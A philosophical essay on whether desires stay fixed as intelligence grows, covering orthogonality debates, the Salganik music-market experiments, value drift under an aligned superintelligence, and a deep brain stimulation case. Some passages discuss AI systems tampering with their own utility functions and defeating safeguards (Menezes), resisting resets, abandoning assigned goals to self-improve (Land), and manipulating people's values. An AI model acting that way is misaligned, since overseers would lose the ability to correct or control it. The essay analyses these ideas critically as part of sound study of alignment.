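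Žižek thinks people cannot avoid the problem by settling for what they simply enjoy. Carrigan (2024), in *We can't escape the trap of desire*, quotes his claim that the structure of human desire is "a kind of a priori", meaning that people cannot step outside it. They fixate on something beyond their ordinary satisfactions, and it may hurt as well as excite them. Carrigan adds that a balanced life of pure satisfaction is itself something people fixate on. If so, a promise that technology will give everyone what they want would appeal partly because nobody has yet experienced getting everything they want.

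If this account is right, the objects of people's desire will change repeatedly while the pattern of desiring stays the same. That would contradict the stability claim if "wants" means particular things, such as a cigarette or a father, but support a version of it if "wants" means the pattern. The account also implies that people will be disappointed when they get things too easily. Psychologists could test this by giving some people an object at once and making others wait or work for it. But if those who got it at once were delighted, a Lacanian could say that they had satisfied a need and that their desire had moved elsewhere. Researchers can therefore test only a much more modest claim than that desire always works this way.

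### Deleuze and Guattari on desire as production

The philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari rejected Lacan's starting point in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), arguing that desire lacks nothing and produces things by making connections. A child playing with blocks puts one on another, sees that the result looks like a tower, and then wants a wall around it. She didn't start by missing a finished castle she had in mind. Deleuze and Guattari thought that people do experience lack, but that society organizes it, partly by making sure that some people go without amid plenty. This is close to Galbraith's view that producers create the gaps they fill, although Deleuze and Guattari extended it to desire in general.

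In their 2015 paper *Open-Ended Intelligence*, David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas used related ideas to rethink machine intelligence. Researchers commonly define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which assumes that an agent with goals already exists. Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to explain how such an agent comes about. They drew on Deleuze and on Gilbert Simondon, who used "individuation" to mean the process in which a distinct individual takes shape. In the paper's account, many simple elements interact, some begin to coordinate, and a more or less stable agent emerges, along with a boundary, a view of its surroundings and things that matter to it. Weinbaum and Veitas call this whole process open-ended intelligence.

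If intelligence includes the process that forms goals, the independence claim is false more or less by definition. That does not refute Bostrom, who defines intelligence more narrowly. An agent might acquire its goals as Weinbaum and Veitas describe and then use its planning skill to protect them. Their paper is a stronger objection to the separateness claim. If people are still being shaped, partly by the technology they use, a list of their wants describes one stage of a process that the technology will continue.

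Lacan, like Deleuze and Guattari, expects people to find new wants after satisfying the old ones, so the restlessness of rich people does not favour either side. The two sides disagree about what would happen if a machine removed every obstacle. On the Lacanian view, people would lose interest or find something else to be missing. Deleuze and Guattari would expect them to go on making things, perhaps more freely than before. Painters with private incomes and no need to prove themselves would be worth studying, but many explanations would fit whatever they did. Weinbaum and Veitas's approach is easier to test on machines. Researchers could build a system without assigning it a goal and see whether it developed preferences that stayed the same in new surroundings.

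### Song choice in parallel groups

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) tested social influence by running the same music market several times at once. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated each from one to five stars, and could then download it for free. Those in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each belonged to one of eight "worlds" and also saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every download count started at zero, so the worlds differed only in what their members happened to do.

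The researchers measured a song's success in each world by its share of all downloads there. They measured unpredictability by the average difference in a song's share between pairs of worlds. For example, a song with 6 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another would differ by 4 percentage points for that pair. When people could see the download counts, popular songs became more popular, unpopular songs became less popular, and a song's share varied more between worlds than chance alone would explain. Both effects were stronger in an experiment where the page listed songs by number of downloads than in one where songs appeared in a grid in random order.

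The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, whose rankings the researchers used as their measure of quality. It ranked first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. But a machine that inferred musical taste from downloads would have produced different results in each of the eight worlds, although their members came from the same population.

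Salganik and Watts (2008) then tried to mislead people, which comes closer to the power that Hayek said producers lacked. They inverted the popularity ranking, so that new arrivals among their 12,207 participants saw the least popular songs at the top. For most songs, the false ranking became partly true. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. Galbraith could point to the songs that rose because of false figures, but Hayek could reply that even someone who controlled all the figures could not make people like whatever was at the top.

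Neither experiment shows that anyone acquired a new final goal. The participants probably wanted to hear good music before they started, and with 48 unknown songs and limited time, it was sensible to try the ones that others had downloaded. Some may also have wanted to like what other people liked, but they would have had that wish beforehand too. The fall in downloads under the false ranking suggests that they kept their own tastes and found less that they liked. Little is at stake in downloading a free song, so the results may not apply to decisions about whom to marry or what to believe.

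### Objects that other people reach for

In *Your Goal Is Mine*, Maël Lebreton and colleagues (2012) looked for Girard's triangle more directly. They showed people short videos of everyday objects such as food, toys, clothes and tools. Some objects lay untouched, while others were the goal of someone's action. In one video, for example, a hand picked up a sweet, and in another a similar sweet of a different colour stayed on the table. Participants rated how much they would like to have each object, and on average they gave higher ratings to those they had seen someone else pursue.

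The researchers also scanned participants' brains. Watching the actions engaged what is often called the mirror neuron system, a network that is active both when people act and when they see others act. The ratings corresponded to activity in other areas, which help to assign value. The more strongly the mirror neuron system influenced those areas, the more a participant's ratings tended to follow what other people did. This is a possible mechanism for how people pick up desires from others without speaking to them.

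But the videos tested only the first step of Girard's theory. Participants did not compete for the sweets, and they had no reason to admire the person whose hand they saw or to think that a sweet would make them more like that person. They may also have taken the action as evidence that the sweet tasted better. And a person who rates a green sweet above a red one because someone picked up the green one still wants something sweet to eat.

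Researchers looking for a change in final goals would have to follow people for years and see what they still wanted after the person they had imitated was gone. A woman might take up sailing because a friend she admires sails, and keep sailing long after they have lost touch. She may have acquired a new final goal from her friend, or she may always have been someone who would enjoy the sea and needed a friend to introduce her to sailing.

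## The objection that greater intelligence would change or end desire

The woman who took up sailing may have acquired a new final goal from a friend. Some philosophers think an agent could also gain or lose final goals just by thinking. If they are right, the independence claim is false. A superintelligence might give up the goal its makers chose and adopt a better one, or stop wanting anything, or want only to become more intelligent.

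### Hume and Kant on superintelligence

Chalmers presents this as a disagreement between Hume, who thought that reason sets no final goals, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others. Chalmers reasons that if more intelligent systems also tend to be more rational, and rationality limits what they can value, then intelligence also limits what they can value. A machine might then reject as irrational the values of the less intelligent machine that built it.

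*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) gives a reason to doubt that rational values would be kind to people. According to the essay, a superintelligence can reliably look after people only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals that others can thwart or relationships that can go badly. Such a machine would be a rational agent, so if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. In trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant. It would then reluctantly set people aside, and they might be worse off than if nobody had tried to make it friendly.

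A reader commenting below the essay disputes its account of Hume and Kant. According to the comment, Hume never denied that facts can change instrumental goals, such as the wish to drink a glass of gin that turns out to be gasoline, and Kant's moral law is a formal principle that a person can obey while still wanting to do wrong. A machine that followed Kant might still want paperclips but refuse to harm anyone to get them. Its desires would be as independent of its intelligence as Hume thought, but nobody could predict its behavior from its desires alone.

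### Reflecting on a goal and keeping it

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for the danger of superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains their objection and answers it. The usual argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon say this premise concerns general intelligence, which covers all human abilities, including ethical reasoning, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to an end. In their view, a machine with general intelligence would reason about ethics better than any person, so it would see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would change its goal.

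Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligence that plays the board game Go. It might work out that it could win by bribing its opponent with money from a bank robbery, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why its thinking should stop before it reaches the idea that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider the idea that killing all humans is bad and conclude that it is false. Greater intelligence makes some claims harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing all humans is not bad if it leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that the killing would be bad and still have no reason to care.

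He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, though he does not know how often it would. When it did, it would follow the goal-preservation rule and judge any alternative by the goal it already had. A machine that makes paperclips would switch to preserving ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, for example because a more powerful machine had promised to supply them in return.

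The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not rise above this narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would never have been to maximize paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. He later acknowledged that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The answer also makes his position hard to refute, since he can explain any change of goal by a deeper goal that did not change. Stigler and Becker's theory of constant tastes has the same problem.

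People revise their goals more readily than Häggström's machine would. He attributes this to confusion, not greater intelligence. People do not know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out several and are easily influenced. He thinks the closest human equivalent to the machine is an addict who robs his poor mother to buy heroin. But the language models that changed course when researchers sent them emails and news articles behaved more like confused people than like the addict. His reply works for an agent that already has a clear goal, but an actual superintelligence might start out without one.

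### Goals that need interpretation

Petersen (2016) argues in *Superintelligence as superethical* that most goals are unclear in this way. A machine told to maximize paperclips would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, and clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a clip must be useful to count, the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the machine will have to learn what its final goal is.

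This raises a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to change its final goal, then the standard behind that reason was its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen proposes that the standard could be coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. In Charles Dickens's story, the miser Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer over money. One could say that he always wanted happiness and found a better means to it, but "happiness" is so vague that most of his reasoning would go into deciding what it consists of.

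Petersen argues from coherence to ethics using a variant of Parfit's example of a man who does not care about future Tuesdays. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, a woman named Hortense has the same indifference and books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes, she will be horrified and cancel, so she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves.

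Software can copy itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that shares its goals. Petersen thinks it would likewise see its past as a series of predecessors, including its designers. It would work out why the designers wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Since they took their own purposes partly from others, the machine would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen considers more or less the same as ethical reasoning.

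The weak step in Petersen's argument is the move from a superintelligence knowing what its makers wanted to wanting the same thing itself. Hortense needs her future self to turn up at the hospital, but a superintelligence may need nothing further from its designers. People who learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce do not usually take this as a reason to have more children. Petersen's method would be very useful to a machine that already wanted to do what its makers meant, but it does not explain why a machine would want that.

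Petersen notes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that someone like the emperor Caligula could coherently try to maximize suffering. He also allows that his argument may not apply to a simple goal, such as maximizing the number of objects with an exact shape, size and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, which is about the chance that six independent steps, each 82 percent likely, would all hold.

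### A mind that stops caring about itself

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also considers blurred boundaries between selves, but he thinks they could lead a machine to want less. *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012), whose title uses the Zen Buddhist term for awakening, describes three kinds of mind that can reason about the world.

- **Pre-reflective.** The mind can tell how things seem from how they are. It could wonder whether everything it perceives is an illusion, but it has not yet done so.
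- **Reflective.** The mind has had this thought, as the philosopher René Descartes did, and has decided that only its own thinking is certain. It now sees itself as cut off from the world, and it struggles with questions such as whether it would survive if someone copied it onto a computer.
- **Post-reflective.** The mind has worked through these questions and no longer feels that they need an answer. It sees no deep division between itself and the world, so its own survival loses its importance.

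Shanahan knows of little reliable evidence that any human has become post-reflective, because evolution built concern for one's own survival into the brain. Becoming post-reflective might be easier for machines. He imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, with enough time in between to finish a train of thought. These AIs would have no lasting "I", so they might conclude only that there is thought, rather than "I think, therefore I am", as Descartes did.

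Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to reproduce or modify itself. If every AI that surpassed human minds were like this and built no successors, the intelligence explosion would stop soon after it began.

This depends on why a machine would become post-reflective. Shanahan suggests that any sophisticated mind has a unified purpose that events can thwart, so it is natural to think of it as conscious and able to suffer. A reflective being can hope to escape suffering altogether, and it will be motivated to become post-reflective if it understands that condition. The argument therefore relies on a strong desire not to suffer, which does not follow from intelligence alone. A machine that felt nothing would not have this desire, and one that did suffer might care more about its work than about ending its suffering.

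A being that stopped caring about itself might also keep wanting other things. Shanahan mentions the Buddhist monk Thích Quảng Đức, who burned himself to death in South Vietnam with a composure that suggests little concern for his own survival. He adds that a martyr who expects to be reborn may still be attached to a self. The monk certainly had a purpose, though, because he was protesting against religious oppression. Similarly, a machine with no interest in its own survival could still want to save trees, and it would build a more intelligent successor if that would save more of them.

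Shanahan says he is not making a prediction. He allows that machines might become far more intelligent before they reach this condition, and that dangerous machines might never reach it.

### Machines that stop working

In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroengineer Ed Boyden gives other reasons why the process might stop. He argues that an intelligent agent achieves little unless it pursues its goals doggedly, and that this motivation may not grow with intelligence. A very advanced machine might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. It might think of so many actions that it could not choose one. Or it might become addicted to something that imitates the satisfaction it was looking for, as people do with drugs and email.

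In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that a function leaves unchanged. The square root of 1 is 1, for example, and taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, then about 3.2, then about 1.8, and eventually a number very close to 1. Boyden suggests that a society could settle into a similar state, perhaps with many people watching online videos forever. Machine improvement could also level off, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, if each generation of machines put less effort into its successor than the previous generation did.

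Boyden's machine still wants to play video games, so it has not lost all desire. It gives up its research only because it wanted results that would outlast the sun. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible by Friday could learn the same facts about the sun and keep working. Boyden concludes that engineers need to build in motivation, along with a desire to pass it on to later machines, and Hume would have agreed that intelligence cannot supply motivation.

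Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, predicts that any superintelligence that people design will become inert. His example is a program that slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid to put them in order. After *n* steps, its utility is

100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* if they are not.

If an AI can solve the tile puzzle in two steps, the best possible score is 98. But a superintelligence could change its utility function so that every arrangement scored infinity, which would leave it no reason to move the tiles. Menezes thinks safeguards would eventually fail, since a superintelligence could by definition find ways around them that no human designer had thought of. Evolved creatures are different because those that lose interest in staying alive and reproducing leave no descendants.

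Menezes assumes that the program wants a high score. If it instead wants the tiles in order, it will judge a change to its utility function by its present one, as Everitt and colleagues' "realistic" agents would. Solving the puzzle scores 98, while spending one step on the change and leaving the tiles out of order scores −1, so it solves the puzzle. Such a program needs no safeguard because it doesn't want to tamper with its goal.

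Some real systems may want the score, but they would not necessarily become inert either. Once every outcome scores infinity, doing nothing is no better than doing anything else. And if a program could only set its score to a very large number, it would have a reason to stop people from resetting it. Menezes also warns that the better designers protect a machine's utility function, the more likely the machine is to start an evolutionary process before it makes the change, and that process could produce machines determined to survive.

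### Intelligence as the only goal

Nick Land, a British philosopher, expects a superintelligence to want more intelligence for its own sake. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes the main passages from Land's blog post "Against Orthogonality". Land agrees with Omohundro and Bostrom that almost any final goal gives an agent reason to preserve itself, gain resources and become more capable, but he claims that these are the only real goals. He writes, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that every final goal in nature began as a means and outgrew its purpose. He concludes that a superintelligence will increasingly ignore the arbitrary goals people give it and work on improving itself, and that AIs that do this will defeat the rest.

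Pollack thinks Land may be right about the history. But if nature has no purposes of its own, Pollack sees nothing to stop him from choosing human happiness over intelligence. He also denies that Land can know there are no purposes beyond nature.

The history gives Land's argument little support. Parents value their children for their own sake, however that love began, so nature has produced at least one final goal that is neither survival nor intelligence. Critics on the online forum LessWrong also object that the goals Land lists are compatible with orthogonality. A machine that becomes more intelligent to save trees still has saving trees as its final goal.

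Land's point about competition is more serious. Suppose one machine devotes all its resources to improving itself and doubles its capability every year, while another spends a tenth on trees and grows by 90 percent a year. If they start level, the first will be 13 times as capable after 50 years. A patient machine that wanted trees could avoid falling behind by putting everything into its own growth for 50 years and planting trees afterwards. But if the competition never ended, it might never plant any. Land could then be right about machines' behavior but wrong about their desires. Competition might also eliminate the impatient machines, but this would replace some agents with others without changing any agent's goal. Some of Land's critics doubt that the competition has to continue, since a world government could in principle stop it.

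Land also has an argument about individual choice. Writers on AI often imagine Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent and might change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. If Gandhi refuses, he trusts something other than intelligence to tell him what to do. Land thinks nobody can defend this choice consistently, because arguing for it already relies on thinking.

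A critic replied that Gandhi could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first try to work out what preserving his values would mean. A defender of Land's argument answered that enough thinking about this would change Gandhi's values anyway. That may be true, but Land's argument is still too weak. Someone who uses reason to make a decision need not want as much of it as possible regardless of what they must give up, just as someone who uses money to buy food need not want to be as rich as possible.

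In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor states the claim that Land seems to need, which is that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. She objects that the standard theories of ideal reasoning do not imply this, because they let an agent have any utility function and any starting probabilities for claims that no evidence could test. She does not accept that goals are completely independent of intelligence either, because beliefs and values are partly entangled, and an agent that learns new concepts may have to rethink what it wants.

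*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later defense of Land, agrees with Taylor about the entanglement but holds that the resulting changes have a direction. It accepts the paperclip maximizer as an illustration that intelligence does not guarantee human values, but objects to using it to assume that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection. This objection is reasonable, since imagining such a machine does not show that it is possible.

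### Armstrong's defense of orthogonality

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that such machines are possible. He defends the orthogonality thesis except for goals that are too complicated to use and goals that concern the agent's own intelligence. He sets aside the question of whether moral truths exist.

Armstrong takes some of his evidence from people. Charles Darwin was humane and Isaac Newton was vindictive, although both were extremely intelligent. People can also work hard for goals they do not share. A man with a gun to his head may put all his ability into whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests that programmers could combine the gunman and the victim in a single program. A simple part would measure progress towards the goal, and an intelligent part that wanted to survive would face deletion if it made too little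 progress.

Armstrong then argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could have. They must also believe that a society would fail to build such an agent even if it spent a million years and huge resources trying. The society would also have to be incapable of pursuing the goal effectively itself, however much it wanted to. He thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

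His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions. Suppose someone connects it to a machine of ordinary intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The machine queries the Oracle about what each plan would lead to and chooses the one that yields the most paperclips. Together, they form a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who thinks this is impossible has to explain why nobody could build an Oracle or connect it to such a machine.

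Armstrong also considers the weaker claim that any superintelligence people build will end up with one of a few goals. He finds this unlikely because designers who wanted a different goal would do everything they could to prevent it. He later suggested an intermediate possibility to Häggström, that reflection might lead machines to several goals, depending on where they started. Designers would then have to start a machine close enough to a good goal.

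These arguments make it hard to believe that a superintelligent paperclip maximizer is impossible. But the machine connected to the Oracle uses it only to find out how to make paperclips and never evaluates whether they are worth making. A follower of Kant could accept that this machine would work and still think that a machine that evaluated its goal would change it.

### Whether a reason can move an agent by itself

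Suppose the machine does ask, and the Oracle correctly answers that it should stop. A follower of Hume would expect it to carry on, because it wants paperclips and has no desire to do what it should. A follower of Kant would expect it to stop if it really understood the answer.

Häggström names three conditions that would have to hold for any superintelligence to act morally. Moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that learns them must be compelled to act on them. Philosophers disagree about all three, and he doubts that they all hold. In the example, the Oracle's answer is true and the machine has learned it, so only the last condition, which he calls moral internalism, remains in question.

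The same question arises about the conclusion that nothing is worth doing. If Boyden's machine never wanted its work to outlast the sun, learning that the sun will burn out can discourage it only if a fact can give an agent a reason to stop, whatever the agent already wants. Land's argument also needs something like this, because showing Gandhi that refusing the pill is inconsistent will not move him unless he cares about consistency or the inconsistency can move him by itself.

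Human experience does not settle whether reasoning alone can produce a new desire. Suppose a woman learns how farmers treat pigs and stops eating bacon. A follower of Hume will say that she already cared about suffering and has discovered what this requires, while a follower of Kant will say that she recognized a reason to stop and that this gave her the desire to do so. The woman herself may not know which explanation is true.

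Researchers could examine a machine more closely than they can her, but they might still disagree about the result. If it stopped making paperclips, a follower of Hume could say it must have wanted to do the right thing all along, much as Häggström told Lindenfors. If it continued, a follower of Kant could say it had not fully understood the Oracle. To decide between them, researchers would need to find out what the machine wanted before it asked and how well it understood the answer, without inferring either from whether it stopped.

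## Whether human wants stay the same once machines serve them

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks human wants have been stable for a very long time but will not be for much longer. In *Homo Deus* (2017), the transcript of a Carnegie Council talk, he says that people today have the same bodies, brains and minds as the people who painted the caves at Lascaux. He expects the next great revolution to change people themselves, as they learn to engineer minds, and thinks Homo sapiens as we know it will very probably disappear within a century or two.

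In a passage from his earlier book *Sapiens*, quoted in ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity*, Harari writes that people may soon be able to engineer their desires, so the real question they face is "What do we want to want?" Maria, the smoker, can answer this for cigarettes because she has plenty of other wants to judge them by. The question is much harder to answer if all her wants can change at once.

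### The desires of those who redesign desire

The writer C. S. Lewis described this difficulty in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always power that some people have over others. Those who own the aeroplanes and radio stations can refuse to share them, or can use them for bombs and propaganda. Earlier generations also have this power over later ones. A generation that could shape its descendants as it pleased would leave them weaker, however good their machines were, because it would already have decided how they would use them. In the last stage Lewis imagined, a few hundred "Conditioners" choose what billions of later people will want.

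Teachers have always tried to shape children, but in the past they thought the values they taught applied to themselves too. Lewis called this shared morality the Tao. The Conditioners see morality as one more thing they know how to produce, so it cannot guide them. For example, they cannot rely on their own sense of duty to decide whether the next generation should have one, because they are deciding whether a sense of duty is worth having. Lewis concluded that they would act on whichever impulse felt strongest at the time.

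Lewis considered an answer that closely resembles the promise of the singularity. The Conditioners could note that most people like food, sex, art and long life, and arrange for everyone to have more of them. He replied that people do not all like the same things, and that Conditioners without a sense of duty would have no reason to work hard for other people's pleasure.

Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, answers that people who edit their own motives need not follow momentary impulses. His example is a man who likes chocolate and wishes he did not. Before changing anything, the man could find out why he likes it, what part it has played in his life and what would follow from losing the taste. He would still decide by motives he already had, but he would draw on many of them. Jordan adds that the strength of an impulse depends on a person's existing motives, so nobody ever stands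 outside all values in the way Lewis imagined.

This is convincing for one man and one food, since nearly all his other wants stay the same while he examines this one, but less convincing for a long series of changes. Jordan himself says that everything after the first decision depends on the person's state of mind when making it, and that someone who could reverse a change might no longer want to. He also deliberately leaves out the Conditioners' power over other people, which was half of Lewis's argument. Even a reader who rejects the Tao can accept that whoever redesigns desire has to start from some desires, and that another designer would have started from different ones.

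### A machine that follows wants and also shapes them

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI researcher, thinks a superintelligence that wanted only what people want would create a new problem. It might seem to solve this one, since it would have no preferences of its own about what people should become. In *What's Your P(WEIRD)?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, he supposes that developers have built such a machine. Most people then expect a utopia that begins with something like Amodei's forecast. He thinks this makes sense only if the machine is much better than people at getting them what they want and human values hardly change. He accepts the first condition but rejects the second.

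Dearnaley divides human values into a genetic part, which is much the same in everyone, and a cultural part, which varies between societies and usually changes slowly. Galbraith and Girard described how producers and neighbours affect the cultural part. A superintelligence could affect both parts. It could design conversations and entertainment to influence each person individually, which Dearnaley expects to begin as soon as such a machine exists. Later it could help people develop drugs that strengthen or weaken any drive, implants that alter the brain, and genetic changes that their children would inherit.

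He compares the result to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane attached to its front. As the car moves, it disturbs the air that turns the vane. Similarly, the machine acts on what people want, which changes what they want, and it then acts on the new wants. He doubts that the machine could avoid this by trying to leave people's values alone. So much of life would depend on the machine that nobody could work out what people in the same society would have wanted without it.

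In a system like this, values might settle down, swing back and forth like fashions, or move quickly in one direction as people compete to be more virtuous than each other. They might also drift without ever returning to where they were, which Dearnaley thinks is rather likely.

A simple model shows how wandering could take people somewhere they would have refused to go. Let a single number stand for a society's values, and suppose that people approve any change of up to 5 points from where they are now. If every generation moves 5 points in the same direction, after 20 changes the society is 100 points from where it started, although nobody ever approved a change of more than 5. If each change is equally likely to go in either direction, the typical distance after *n* changes is

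5 × √*n*,

so it takes about 400 changes to get 100 points away. This is much slower, but the distance has no limit.

Suppose that before each change, something pulls the society 10 percent of the way back to its starting point. The typical distance then levels off at 5 / √(1 − 0.9²), or about 11.5 points. In Dearnaley's account, inherited human nature currently provides this pull by drawing people back from the extremes of their culture. Genetic engineering could remove it. If a society edited its children to love blue cheese during a craze for it, the children would still love it after the craze had passed.

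Dearnaley fears that people will end up with values that we would reject even if we fully understood them, and that most people will have approved each step on reflection. He puts the probability at roughly 50 percent, a personal estimate with no calculation behind it, and says he could very easily be wrong.

Some readers of the post thought human wants would stay the same. One asked what would keep values changing once people had resolved the contradictions in their moral views. Dearnaley answered that much cultural change is no better thought out than changes in skirt length. Another reader objected that a well-designed superintelligence would know how poorly people understand their own wants, and would not just accept whatever they wanted at each moment. This objection is stronger, because the loop works only if the machine keeps adjusting to people's latest values. Designers could instead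 have it give weight to what earlier people wanted, or to what people would want if they knew more. But they would have to decide how much weight to give, and enough weight would stop values from changing at all.

### Fixing final goals at once

One commenter would welcome that result for final goals. He thinks people confuse final goals with instrumental ones, which ought to change as people learn. Suppose a man wants all humans to flourish but believes some group is less than human. When he gets to know a few of its members, he drops the belief and starts to care how they fare. According to the commenter, the man's final goal stayed the same, and he only learned what it requires. The commenter argues that facts cannot show a final goal to be mistaken, so a change in one is almost certainly a loss. He would therefore lock in everyone's final goals as soon as superintelligence arrives, and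 he predicts that a properly aligned machine would do so without being told.

This extends the goal-preservation rule from a single agent to all of humanity. To follow it, the machine would have to know which human goals are final. The commenter proposes asking people why they want something. If they name a further goal, what they wanted is an instrumental goal, and if they just want it, it is a final one.

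Dearnaley replies that people cannot sort their wants so cleanly, because evolution made many means of survival feel like ends in themselves. For example, dying people ask for water although it will not save them. The commenter answers that these people want to stop feeling thirsty, and that why evolution made them thirsty does not matter.

He seems to be right about thirst, but his test works less well for other wants. If someone asks Maria why she spends her evenings with friends, she may say that it makes her happy, or that she just likes to. She could sincerely give either answer, because she has never had to choose between happiness and her friends. But if the machine locked in happiness rather than friendship, it could later replace her friends with a drug. Her casual answer to a question she had never considered would then permanently determine her life.

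Dearnaley also points out that many people want to change their own goals. Most Christians want to become better Christians, which partly means coming to care about different things. Lock-in would either stop them halfway or need an exception for this kind of growth, and people who wanted other kinds of growth could ask for exceptions too.

In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill gave another reason to avoid lock-in. People who fixed today's best guesses forever could build in errors they cannot yet see. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, calls for AI systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Threats are clearly illegitimate and good arguments are clearly legitimate, but it is harder to classify a machine that tells someone only true things while selecting the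 ones that will change her values the most.

Dearnaley wonders whether a society could lock in just a few abstract features that its descendants would always endorse, but he does not list any. He would worry less if people settled other star systems, since separate societies would drift in different directions and some would probably keep what others lost. But he expects people to change themselves long before they can travel that far.

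### Values across generations

Drift is a serious danger only if human wants can change a great deal. Opinion surveys show that some attitudes can do so within a lifetime. Gallup found that approval of marriage between Black and white people rose among Americans from 4 percent in 1958 to 94 percent in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023.

The commenter could treat these as changes of belief. A woman who always thought that couples in love should be able to marry may have stopped believing that some couples were an exception. But a man who once valued racial separation for its own sake and no longer does has lost a final goal. Both would give Gallup the same answer, so we cannot tell from the percentages how many people changed in each way. The percentages still make lock-in look riskier. If a machine had fixed American values in 1958 and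 counted disapproval of these marriages as a final goal, it would have preserved an attitude that nearly everyone now rejects.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied broader priorities, using surveys conducted in Western Europe from 1970. Respondents chose the two most important of four national aims: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose the other two postmaterialists. In the early 1970s there were roughly four materialists for every postmaterialist, but by about 2000 the two groups were nearly equal in size.

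Inglehart thought that people care most about whatever was scarce when they were growing up, and largely keep those priorities as adults. On this account, much of the change in values came from younger people replacing older ones who had lived through war and hunger. A population's values can therefore change a lot while most of its members keep theirs. If machines extended life to 150 years, as Amodei suggests, they would slow this kind of change.

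A shift in priorities is also weak evidence of new final goals. Someone who has never gone hungry may rank free speech above food prices even if she values food as much as her grandmother did. Stigler and Becker would say the two women have the same tastes but grew up in different circumstances.

### A new taste that switched off with the battery

Doctors have changed one man's preferences by stimulating his brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, "Mr. B.", who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain that helps to process reward. Within about six months, his score on a standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

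Mr. B. had never cared much about music, though for decades he had liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About six months after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. But whenever the stimulator ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favorites.

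Because the taste came and went with the current, the stimulation very probably caused it, although nobody tested this under controlled conditions. Stigler and Becker usually explain an acquired taste by saying that practice makes listening more rewarding. That does not fit well here, since the effects of years of practice would not disappear when a battery ran out. They could say instead that the current changed how much enjoyment he got from an hour of Cash's music, and that he wanted enjoyment all along. Mantione and colleagues also suggest that the music may have suited his new confidence. He had begun to call himself "Mr. B. II", and he felt like the hero of a film when he listened.

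If Mr. B. wanted to hear Cash for its own sake, he gained a final goal, though a minor one. The case report does not describe any change in, for example, his view of honesty or his feelings for his wife. He agreed to the operation to treat his illness. Nobody foresaw that he would come to love Johnny Cash, so nobody could have asked him beforehand whether he wanted to. Approving each step gives people less control than it seems to if the steps have side effects like this.

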